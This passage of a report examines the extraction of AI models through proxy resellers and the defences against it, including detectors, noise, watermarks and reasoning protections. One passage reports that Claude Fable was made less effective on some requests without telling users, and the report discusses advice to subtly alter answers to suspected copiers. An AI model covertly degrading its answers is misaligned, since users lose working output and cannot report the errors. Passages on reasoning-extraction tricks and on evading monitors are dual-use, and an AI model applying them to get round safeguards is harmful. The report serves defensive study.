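The choice of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller interested only in profit might also offer only American ones. MiniMax also had an ordinary reason to hide its ownership, since Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from its services. The stronger evidence is that MiniMax develops models and, if Anthropic is right that it owned the service, could have read every conversation its customers had with models from two of its main competitors. That would have given it both the means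 and a motive to collect training data. Showing that it did so would require finding the stored conversations or a model trained on them.

### People whose conversations travelled further than they knew

People who choose a transfer station may suspect that its operator can read their requests. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek had less warning because they thought they were using those companies' own models. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise submitted internal code and working credentials from several major companies. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded the material to Claude in both cases.

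The person on camera had no part in these transactions, and neither did many of the people whose names and contact details appear in someone else's work documents. Across the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi campaigns, Anthropic found personal and company data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many had used routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though in Xiaomi's case Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

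Anthropic could describe these conversations because it had received and examined them. That helped expose the practice, but it also means that an American company has seen the work of engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and of the IT operator handling a Russian defence agency's data. Customers had no opportunity to object to how either company handled their data.

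Sharing an account can also expose customers to one another. To save computing, providers temporarily store their processing of long prompts and tell the customer when a new request has reused it. If two customers of a proxy service share a credential, one of them can submit a document and learn from that notice whether someone else recently submitted the same one. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this on all five gateways, using only their own test accounts. On OpenRouter, it worked for 12 of the 28 models they tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. The method usually reveals only that a known document is in use, but on one route they could also recover a short piece of text they had not known in advance. They estimate that keeping customers separate would raise a gateway's costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

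Customers who suffer such a leak may have nobody to complain to. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services it covered, and that four had closed by the time it was written. An operator in Shanghai announced in May that police had detained him for 37 days for obtaining model access illegally, and that he couldn't afford to refund his customers' balances.

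Qian reports that agents recruit people in Africa and Latin America to pass identity checks in person, and the accounts may depend on these recruits. Someone who sells a face scan for a few dollars could later be blamed for what a stranger does with the account, and the buyer could reuse the scan to open a bank account.

### How much of the trade feeds extraction

*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes a shadow market that helps Chinese AI companies get around US export controls. Some of the customers are AI companies, but most of the independent evidence is about people with more ordinary aims. Willison says buyers want cheap tokens, a way around regional blocks and, in some cases, data for distillation. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, reports that Chinese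 businesses, from start-ups to large technology companies, have been getting around Anthropic's restrictions to use its models. The academics in the CISPA study wanted to run experiments.

DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots were among the four most common sources for the free-access projects that Hou and colleagues counted. Users in China can reach both legally, which suggests that price matters even where there is no regional block.

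Heavy use of a proxy service is not always extraction. Anthropic reports that a China-based studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps got access to Claude through resellers and used it to write about 2.36 million messages for invented characters in two weeks. That is nearly six times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi's copying campaign, so a provider that looked only at volume would have mistaken the dating apps for the larger copying operation.

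So most buyers probably just want to use the models. Most of the traffic could still come from copying, because one copier can send as many requests as thousands of ordinary customers. Poison Claude had 881 registered users when Okta examined it. Assuming each made 100 requests a day, the service would send about 88,000. Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million a day is about 34 times that.

Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade to compare with the alleged campaigns. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the article's summary gives the number as "over 10,800". Neither figure shows how many people use each server or what they ask. Hou and colleagues counted software projects, 93% of them created in 2026, but a project may have thousands of users or none.

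Resale makes it even harder to define what share of traffic is extraction. When the programmer in Shenzhen asks about her billing software, she is not extracting anything. If the proxy service sells the exchange to a model developer six months later, her request becomes part of an extraction that neither she nor the provider could have identified when she sent it. Providers can estimate how much of their traffic looks like deliberate copying, but only the proxy operators and their buyers know how much of the rest later became training data.

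## Experiments on rate limits, detection and altered outputs

A provider often can't tell who is behind an account, but it can limit how much each account collects, look for patterns across accounts, or change the answers it sends. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly against simulated attempts to copy a model.

### What a cap on each account can do

Under a rate limit, the shortest time an extraction can take is

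time = queries / (accounts × limit per account).

A million queries at 1,000 a day take 1,000 days on one account and 10 days on 100 accounts.

A limit of that size would have made little difference to the campaigns Anthropic reported. The 24,000 accounts it reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole campaign, so they could have finished in a single day under the limit. At Alibaba's alleged peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which is still under 1,000. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock, too fast for a person typing questions but easy for a coding agent.

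A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have cut the traffic from Alibaba's 3,500 accounts from nearly 3 million exchanges a day to 350,000. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to maintain its original volume. But the limit would also restrict honest programmers, whose coding agents can use 100 requests in a few tasks. It would not have affected the accounts through which Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests, because they averaged about six requests a day each.

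Per-account limits can therefore stop a copier who has only a few accounts. Against a copier with thousands, they work much better if the provider also closes the accounts quickly, which requires recognizing them. At 1,000 queries a day, an account that lasts 30 days yields 30,000 queries, so a copier needs 34 accounts to make a million queries. If the provider closes each account after one day, the copier needs 1,000 accounts.

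### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary use

Since a single query from a copier usually looks ordinary, newer detectors examine a window of traffic, meaning a batch of queries from one account or many. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whether the mix of queries in a window differs from the mix that honest users send. A small language model turns each query into an embedding, and the detector measures how similar the embeddings are to one another. It then calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

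(average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within an honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the window and the honest sample contain the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are instead 0.6 within the window, 0.4 within the honest sample and 0.3 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − (2 × 0.3) = 0.4.

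Liu and his co-authors set the alarm level by comparing honest samples with one another and choosing a value that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded, so the method needs no examples of attacks. They tested it on windows of 1,500 queries. The simulated attackers' queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions and text based on Wikipedia. The honest queries came from public collections of film reviews, news articles, chatbot conversations and similar text.

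| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% (75 queries) | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-positive rate was well below 5%, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 honest samples, which makes the score steadier. An older method caught more of the windows with 5% attack traffic (70.5%) but also flagged 14.2% of the honest windows. The detector needs large windows. In a test on five of the fourteen combinations of attack and honest traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attack traffic when they held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when they held 100.

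An alarm applies to the whole window, so if the window covers many accounts, the provider still has to work out which ones belong to the copier.

### How many honest users a small error rate flags

Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and a copier has 1,000 more. Each account sends enough queries to fill a window, and the detector catches all the copier's accounts.

| False-positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
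|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |

The detector in the experiment wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest accounts. At that rate, three out of four flagged accounts would be honest, because honest accounts outnumber the copier's by 1,000 to one.

Running the test every week adds to the problem. If the errors fell on different accounts at random, about 14% of honest accounts would be flagged at least once in a year. But the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because their work is unusual.

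A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of copying before it acts. If a second test also wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest accounts, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, only nine of the million honest accounts would fail both. But the errors are probably related, since a customer who sends unusual questions may also send them in unusual numbers or at unusual times. An alarm of this kind is a good reason to have someone review an account, but not to ban it automatically.

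### The same test on real conversations

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested several detectors on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, treating each network address as an account. In each test, 50 coordinated simulated accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, and none sent more than a typical user.

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. The MMD test's weekly detection rate was 60% for campaigns that used generated maths problems and 32% for those that used programming problems. However, Khilar had set it to give a false alarm in 1% of weeks, and it gave one in 11.6%, or about six a year instead of one every two years.

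The test probably did worse here because people's interests change from week to week. Liu and colleagues drew their honest windows and their reference samples from the same collections, so the two matched closely. Khilar had to compare each week with earlier ones, as a provider would.

Khilar's best monitor looks for groups of accounts whose subject matter differs from ordinary use in the same way. After settling the design, Khilar ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught every campaign built from a public set of maths problems, with a false-positive rate of 1.9%. It also raised an alarm every time a simulated honest team sent a standard maths test from ten accounts, because it detects groups of accounts with a shared, unusual interest, and people evaluating a model have one too.

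Honest users' activity also looks coordinated when a homework deadline approaches or a company runs a script on several accounts. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Detection gets harder as the service grows. The 50 colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most of these tests, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms.

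However, avoiding detection can reduce how much the copier gains. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign. The campaigns that escaped every detector raised its score on school maths by at most 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for one that was easy to catch. This model could barely do the problems before training. Models that already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format gained just as much from inconspicuous queries. A company with a strong model of its own would therefore lose less by staying hidden if it wanted to improve the use of an existing ability than if it wanted to add a new one.

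### Finding the rest of a campaign by its timing

Once a provider has identified a few of a copier's accounts, the times of their requests can help it find others. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes. A program that shares work among many accounts often makes them take turns, which independent users have no reason to do.

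One of the measures compares how much the number of busy accounts varies with how much each account varies by itself:

*R* = variance of the total number of busy accounts / sum of the individual accounts' variances.

An account that is busy half the time has a variance of 0.25. If two unrelated people use two such accounts, the total has a variance of 0.5, so *R* = 1. If one program alternates between the accounts, exactly one is always busy, so the total never varies and *R* = 0.

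Khilar tested the method on a server set up for the purpose and on records from a commercial AI service, with simulated campaigns added to the records. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked all the others by how likely they were to belong to the campaign. After at most 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a random campaign account above a random honest one 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of campaign software. At 92%, about 240 of 3,000 honest accounts would rank above the average campaign account, which still leaves many accounts to check.

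A legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys produces the same pattern. In Khilar's words, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." The method also needs known accounts to start from. Without any, a search for one common kind of campaign failed on the commercial records.

### Adding noise to confidence scores

A provider can make its answers less useful for training a copy instead of blocking a suspicious account. The oldest method is to round the scores, as in the logistic regression example, but this removes detail for every customer. Later defences used more carefully chosen errors. Diao and colleagues trace one line of this work to 2019, when Orekondy's team proposed altering the scores to misdirect a copy's training as much as possible. A defence from 2020 gave wrong answers only to inputs unlike those the model was built for. It might have disrupted the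 Knockoff Nets attack, which relied on unrelated photographs.

These methods need separate tuning for each model, because noise that hardly affects one model can ruin another. Wang and colleagues' defence, Caliber, avoids most of this tuning by scaling the random noise it adds to the logits according to the gap between the model's highest and second-highest logits. If the typical gap is 4 in one model and 2 in another, the first needs noise with twice the standard deviation for a comparable effect. The provider chooses how accurate the answers to a suspicious account should be, and a fitted curve gives the amount of noise. Across 25 combinations of image models and datasets, the accuracy came within 1.1% of the target on average.

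Caliber has two mathematical guarantees. The first is that more noise always means less agreement with the model's normal predictions, so the provider can set the level of agreement precisely. The second limits how efficiently an attacker can recover the scores for one input by repeating the query and combining the noisy answers. When the noise is new each time, averaging *M* answers reduces its variance to 1/*M* of the original, and no other way of combining them has a better worst case. This guarantee doesn't limit how good a copy can become by learning from many different inputs, which is what extraction involves.

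The researchers measured that effect in image models that recognize 100 kinds of object and language models that answer multiple-choice exam questions. The noise used in the table leaves the target with about three-quarters of its normal accuracy.

| Model | Before copying | Normal scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image target | – | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Three image copies | – | 59.7–61.0% | 49.3–51.5% |
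| Language target, 7 billion parameters | – | 72.0% | 53.1% |
| Copy, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| Copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| Copy, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

Training on about 12,000 noisy answers left the two larger language copies slightly worse than they began. The image copies still learned a lot. They lost between 8.6 and 10.8 points of accuracy, less than the target's 16.8, because training on thousands of noisy answers averages out part of the noise. An honest customer flagged by mistake would therefore lose more accuracy than the copier's model did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider could flag accounts more freely if the penalty were noise instead of a ban. That is risky because, given the base rates, most of the people affected could be honest.

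In a separate test, an attacker who averaged 16 answers to each query recovered almost all the lost accuracy, so the noise multiplied the number of queries needed by about 16. If the provider instead gave each input its own fixed noise, repeating the exact same query did not help the attacker. Caliber works best for services that return scores. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported collected written answers, on which the researchers have not tested Caliber.

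### Altering what a language model writes

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, does something similar for text. At each step it shifts the target model's choice towards tokens that would make a small stand-in student model learn badly. In the original tests it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by 20%. Every customer gets the less accurate output unless the provider restricts the method to suspicious accounts.

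Even this result depended on a copier who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) tested the same defence against a more active copier. With routine cleaning of the answers and twice as many queries, the student model recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at three of the five defence strengths tested. At higher strengths, the defence spoiled so many answers that honest users would have to repeat their questions. A copier who repeated questions no more often than those users also recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

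*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with no extra queries. The attacker's student model learned more from the most useful answers and less from the rest, which raised its accuracy by roughly 50% compared with training on all answers equally. On school maths problems, the strongest existing defence took 2.9 times as long as normal to generate an answer. The paper's own defence took 1.6 times as long and, against the more capable student, gave up much less protection than earlier tests had implied.

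*DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences against a simple attacker and describes its results as upper bounds on the protection those defences provide. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) says that earlier studies largely did not examine adaptive attackers.

### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), by Diao and colleagues, avoids the base-rate problem because it applies to every user and doesn't need to identify suspicious accounts. It leaves the quality of each answer unchanged.

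A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. LADS sorts prompts by subject and counts how many times each account has asked about each subject. It then sets the random numbers from the subject and the count. Two accounts that each ask their first question about quadratic equations therefore get the same numbers, and if their questions are identical, they get the same answer. When either account asks a second question on the subject, it gets new numbers.

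Someone with one account can't see any difference, because each answer is as random as before and independent of that account's other answers. A copier with many accounts collects answers that resemble one another. In the simplest version, which ignores subjects, 50 accounts making 20,000 requests each receive a million answers, of which only 20,000 are distinct. With a fiftieth as many independent answers, the 1/√*n* bound on how much worse a student does on new questions is about seven times (√50) larger. In the full version, the benefit depends on the copier having many more accounts than subjects, so a campaign that covers many subjects weakens it.

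The experiments used a large Qwen model as the teacher. The figures are the percentage points each student gained from training on its answers.

| Test | Student | Normal answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 19.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 |
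| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The students kept 56% to 81% of the normal gain, so LADS made the answers less valuable but not useless. The test also favoured the defence, because the simulated copier sent ten rewordings of every question and so had many near-duplicates to lose. In a second experiment, with image generators, LADS ruined the copies when accounts shared all their random numbers and the system sorted every request correctly. When the sharing and the sorting accuracy were both 70%, the copies were only slightly worse than normal.

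Some legitimate users would notice the effects of LADS. A research team that used many accounts to measure how much a model's answers vary would see too little variety, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving such users separate access. They did not test LADS against a copier who knew about the defence and adapted to it, and they say that the difficulty of adapting does not guarantee security.

### Watermarks and fingerprints as proof after the fact

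If a provider can't prevent copying, it may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its model's text. In a common design, which Zhou and colleagues describe, a secret rule based on the previous token puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A reader doesn't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count them. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *g* green ones, the test statistic is

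*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 240 of a text's 400 tokens are green, when chance would give about 200. Then *z* = 40/10 = 4. In theory, only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

A student model trained on watermarked text can learn the watermark's pattern. *TextSeal* (2026) trained students on reasoning traces with three kinds of watermark and detected all three in the students, far above the level needed for statistical significance. The test examines the student's own predictions, so it is easiest to use on models whose weights are public. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a stand-in student to choose a pattern that a real student is more likely to learn. This gave a better balance between text quality and detection than a green-list watermark.

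Theoretical false-positive rates are not always accurate. *VOW* (2026) ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts at a setting that should have produced ten false positives. Two produced six and ten, but a third, SelfHash, produced 136. A company that relied on SelfHash's theoretical rate would overstate the strength of its evidence by a factor of almost 14.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that watermarks survive light editing but not every kind of rewriting, and that there is a theoretical limit on how robust a watermark can be without reducing the quality of the text. Zhou and colleagues report that people can also learn enough from a service's answers to forge its watermark.

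Even a genuine match proves only that a model was trained on the provider's text. The developer might have bought the text from a proxy service or collected it from public websites, where customers post many AI-written answers.

A fingerprint is a distinctive way of responding that an owner can look for in a suspected copy. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to respond in a particular way within one subject. The method detected its fingerprint in all 57 tests on modified versions of three models and had no false positives on three unmarked models. The detection result is impressive, but three unmarked models are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A method that wrongly flagged 60% of unmarked models would still make no errors on three of them about once in 16 attempts.

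Recognizing a modified version of a model is also easier than recognizing a new one trained on its answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested the harder case with a Llama-2 model before and after it was trained on a Mistral model's answers. The paper's own method gave the model a score of 0.31 before training and 0.88 after. None of the three rival methods gave it a higher score after training, so they would have missed the copy. The test included only one copy, so it is too early to say that the new method is reliable.

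### Whether the attackers adapted and the traffic was real

A defence can do well in an experiment because the simulated attacker never adapts to it, or because the legitimate traffic is unusually uniform. Tests of the main designs differ in whether the attacker adapts and in how varied the legitimate traffic is.

| Defence | Traffic or data | Did the simulated copier adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| MMD detector (Liu and colleagues) | Public datasets | Yes, on one task |
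| Group monitor (Khilar) | Real chatbot conversations with simulated campaigns | Yes, in several ways |
| Timing method (Khilar) | Commercial service's records with simulated campaigns, and a test server | Yes, in several ways |
| Caliber (Wang and colleagues) | Public images and exam questions | Partly, by repeating queries |
| Antidistillation sampling | Public maths problems | Only in later tests by other researchers |
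| LADS (Diao and colleagues) | Public maths and programming questions, and images | No |

Liu and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker made its queries look more like ordinary traffic. When those queries made up 5% of a window, the detection rate fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. The copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. This is encouraging, but the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, which is very different from copying a coding agent.

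There is reason to be cautious about extraction defences that have been tested little or not at all against attackers who adapt to them, because such attackers have beaten defences against other attacks on language models. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. The attacks got past all twelve, and past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

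Outside researchers have difficulty getting more realistic traffic than WildChat, which records people chatting with a free chatbot. The reported campaigns mostly used APIs and coding tools, where honest customers also send long runs of similar requests. A provider could run Khilar's published program on its own logs to measure how similar its honest customers' queries are to one another, without first identifying any copiers.

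## Results of defences in deployed services

Providers can test defences on real traffic, which outside researchers lack. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the results of tightening defences on their services. Both focused on protecting reasoning traces, which copiers often want more than the final answers.

### The layers around a model's reasoning

A provider that hides a model's reasoning from customers must still give the model access to it, because in a long conversation the model needs the reasoning behind its earlier answers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API gives the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, called a thinking block. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request. The customer can't read it, but Claude can, and a user could get Claude to print the block's contents by changing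 the earlier part of the conversation.

Anthropic's API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, unless the developer has set it to remove the block and continue. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API removes the reasoning automatically when someone edits an earlier message. Either way, the model can't repeat its old reasoning because it doesn't see it in the altered conversation.

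On some of its newest models, Anthropic also ties each block of encrypted reasoning to the account that created it and to any linked accounts, such as others in the same organization. If Anthropic bans a copier who has saved 10,000 conversations containing these blocks, the copier can't open a new account and go on extracting reasoning from them. The rule also protects customers who accidentally publish a transcript, because strangers can't get Claude to reveal private information from the reasoning inside it.

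OpenAI and Anthropic both use classifiers, which are models that flag suspected extraction attempts in requests or answers. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's classifiers also check text that a model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak that way too. Identity checks happen earlier, when a customer opens an account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic responded to the February campaigns in part by strengthening verification for educational, research and start-up accounts.

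The layers of defence have gaps. Anthropic applies the check on edited conversations to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it exempts accounts created before 31 August 2026. It started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse from them. The exemption spares established customers some trouble, but it also applies to anyone using a stolen key from an older account.

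### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic announced in October that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. The figure doesn't show how many ordinary answers they still collect.

The range is also wide, because a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. Even a 99% cut might not stop a big campaign. It would leave about 1.5 million of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller model.

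Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a copier who took 100 million tokens through accounts Anthropic recognized now takes 90 million of them through unrecognized accounts, the company will record a 90% fall even though the copier still takes the same amount. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a provider's own logs are a poor way to rule it out. Copiers may also have switched to other companies' models, which would be a real success for Anthropic but would not reduce copying overall.

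许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier has also blocked several new kinds of attack, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. This is encouraging, because a defence that stops only familiar attacks soon becomes obsolete. The result would be more encouraging if the developers had not trained the classifier on similar examples, but 许 doesn't say whether they had.

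If the false-positive rate counts requests, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one honest request in 1,000. A coding agent that sends 1,000 requests a day could still be wrongly blocked almost every day. The errors probably never affect most customers but affect a few repeatedly, because their work involves asking models how they reached an answer.

许 also reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each. At that rate, an account closed after two hours would have made about 70 exchanges, but only some of the bans were that fast.

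The number of bans is a weaker measure of success. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for all causes between July and December 2025, or about 56,000 a week. At that rate, tens of thousands of distillation bans would equal a few days to two weeks of total bans. Proxy networks also replace banned accounts quickly.

Anthropic also tested how much hiding the reasoning matters. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% for students trained on summaries. The difference is hard to judge without the students' scores before training, which are not reported. If they started at 50%, training on summaries produced 72% of the improvement that full reasoning did, but if they started at 70%, it produced only 17%. The independent study described earlier suggests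 that further reinforcement learning could narrow the gap.

### What OpenAI's figures count

On 20 November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract reasoning from its newest model succeeded much less often. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives average success rates from an internal test of 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to O'Shei, these rates are for extracting reasoning left over from earlier prompts in a conversation.

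DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models. An AI system wrote this news summary, according to its disclaimer, so these figures need to be confirmed against OpenAI's original account. If they are correct, reasoning about the current request is now the easier target.

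An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack in the test succeeds once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 succeeds every time and the rest always fail. The second case would be much worse for OpenAI, because a copier who discovered the reliable attack would use only that one. A useful report would therefore include the success rate of the best attack as well as the average, and whether the attackers knew about the new defences and had time to adapt to them.

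The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is a reduction of 99.6%, which seems better than Anthropic's 90 to 99%. But the two companies measured different things. The amount of reasoning a copier collects is

tokens collected = attempts × success rate × tokens per success.

Anthropic reported the change in the total amount collected, as far as it could detect it, which doesn't show how often an individual attack succeeds. OpenAI reported the change in the success rate in a test. If OpenAI's defences made the success rate 270 times lower and a copier responded by making 27 times as many attempts, the copier would collect a tenth as much, a fall of 90%. If the copier gave up instead, the fall would be 100%. OpenAI's test can't show which of these happened.

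| Figure | What it measures | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 90–99% lower | Reasoning tokens that detected copiers obtained | Live service |
| Anthropic: below 0.1% | Classifier's false positives | Not specified by 许 |
| OpenAI: 54.0% to 0.2% | Success in extracting reasoning from earlier prompts | Internal test |
| OpenAI: 22.9% to 0.9% (DoNews) | Success in extracting reasoning from the current request | Internal test |

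The defences are recent, and outsiders have not been able to check either company's results. The OpenAI result would be easier to reproduce, since a team with permission could run a fixed set of attacks against both models. Checking Anthropic's result would require access to its traffic and its method of identifying copiers' accounts.

### The advice to alter suspicious answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 recommends that US AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, traffic on the scale of a large company's, and heavy use relative to an account's subscription. It also advises them to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected extractors, to make copying less rewarding, and to compare activity with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because a campaign spread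 across several of them may look small to each one.

Altering answers has an advantage over blocking them. A blocked copier learns that the provider has noticed, and can change accounts or methods and try again. If the answers are slightly worse instead, the copier may pay for them, train a model on them and discover the problem weeks later.

However, the advisory also says that copiers have sophisticated ways of checking answers for signs of such countermeasures. Ordinary users lack these methods, and a programmer whose account has been wrongly flagged may accept subtly faulty code because the model has been reliable before. A copier checking thousands of answers is much better placed to notice. In the earlier base-rate example, three out of four flagged accounts were honest, so a provider that altered its answers to flagged accounts would mostly be deceiving honest customers.

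Anthropic tried hidden restrictions for a related purpose in June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that when a request looked like distillation, the newly released Claude Fable 5 visibly passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. But on requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic deliberately made Fable less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

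The essay objects that users can't report mistakes they don't know about, so Anthropic doesn't receive complaints that would help it correct its classifier. The writer's friends who worked on AI safety couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the restriction and were very reluctant to use Fable at all. The restriction therefore also harmed people whose answers Anthropic may never have altered.

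Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. Hidden ones, the company said, could target requests more narrowly and allow an earlier release of the model. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and began visibly redirecting flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The episode concerned a different kind of request, but the advisory's recommendation involves the same problem.

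The agencies' advice to make hidden changes is therefore hard to defend when an account has only been flagged automatically. A visible block or switch to a weaker model gives the copier some information, but it also lets an honest customer complain or go elsewhere. Hidden changes are easier to justify once a person has reviewed strong evidence against an account, although many unrelated people may share that account through a proxy service. A provider could instead make answers less useful for training without making them wrong. For example, it could shorten the summary of the reasoning but still give a customer a working fix for a billing bug.

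### Who bears the costs

Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing copiers' traffic, which 许 reports amounted to trillions of tokens. Copiers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing keeps their income and avoids the cost of defences. Anthropic urged other providers to adopt similar defences, since copiers can otherwise turn to whichever good model has the weakest protection. Anthropic has a commercial interest in other providers doing so, because its rivals would then also have to turn away business.

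Some defences burden legitimate customers. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* from June says that the model's safety checks, including the one for attempts to extract its summarized reasoning, are deliberately conservative and that benign technical work sometimes triggers them. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

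Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts more expensive, and a low false-positive rate keeps the total charged to honest customers small. But those customers still pay for requests that produced nothing, and the charge doesn't reach copiers who use stolen cards or keys. A provider could solve much of this by refunding wrongful blocks on request, since few copiers would want their accounts reviewed.

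The limits on editing conversations also break some existing software. Developers often replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to save money, or add tools and reminders partway through. Anthropic offers replacement methods for these tasks, and says that leaving conversations unchanged lets the API reuse stored processing more often, which lowers costs. Developers who instead let the API drop the old reasoning may use significantly more output tokens, because the model has to redo that reasoning. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, handle the change automatically, but independent developers, some of whom compete with those products, have to adapt their software themselves.

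Hiding reasoning also makes it harder to supervise AI agents. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. An agent preparing to delete the wrong database may reveal the mistake in its reasoning several steps before it acts. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, and a summary might still reveal the mistake, but the customer then depends on the provider's summarizer to include it. Auditors investigating an incident have the same difficulty. Providers could give vetted auditors and customers with high-risk systems fuller access under contract, but attackers would then have a reason to steal those accounts.

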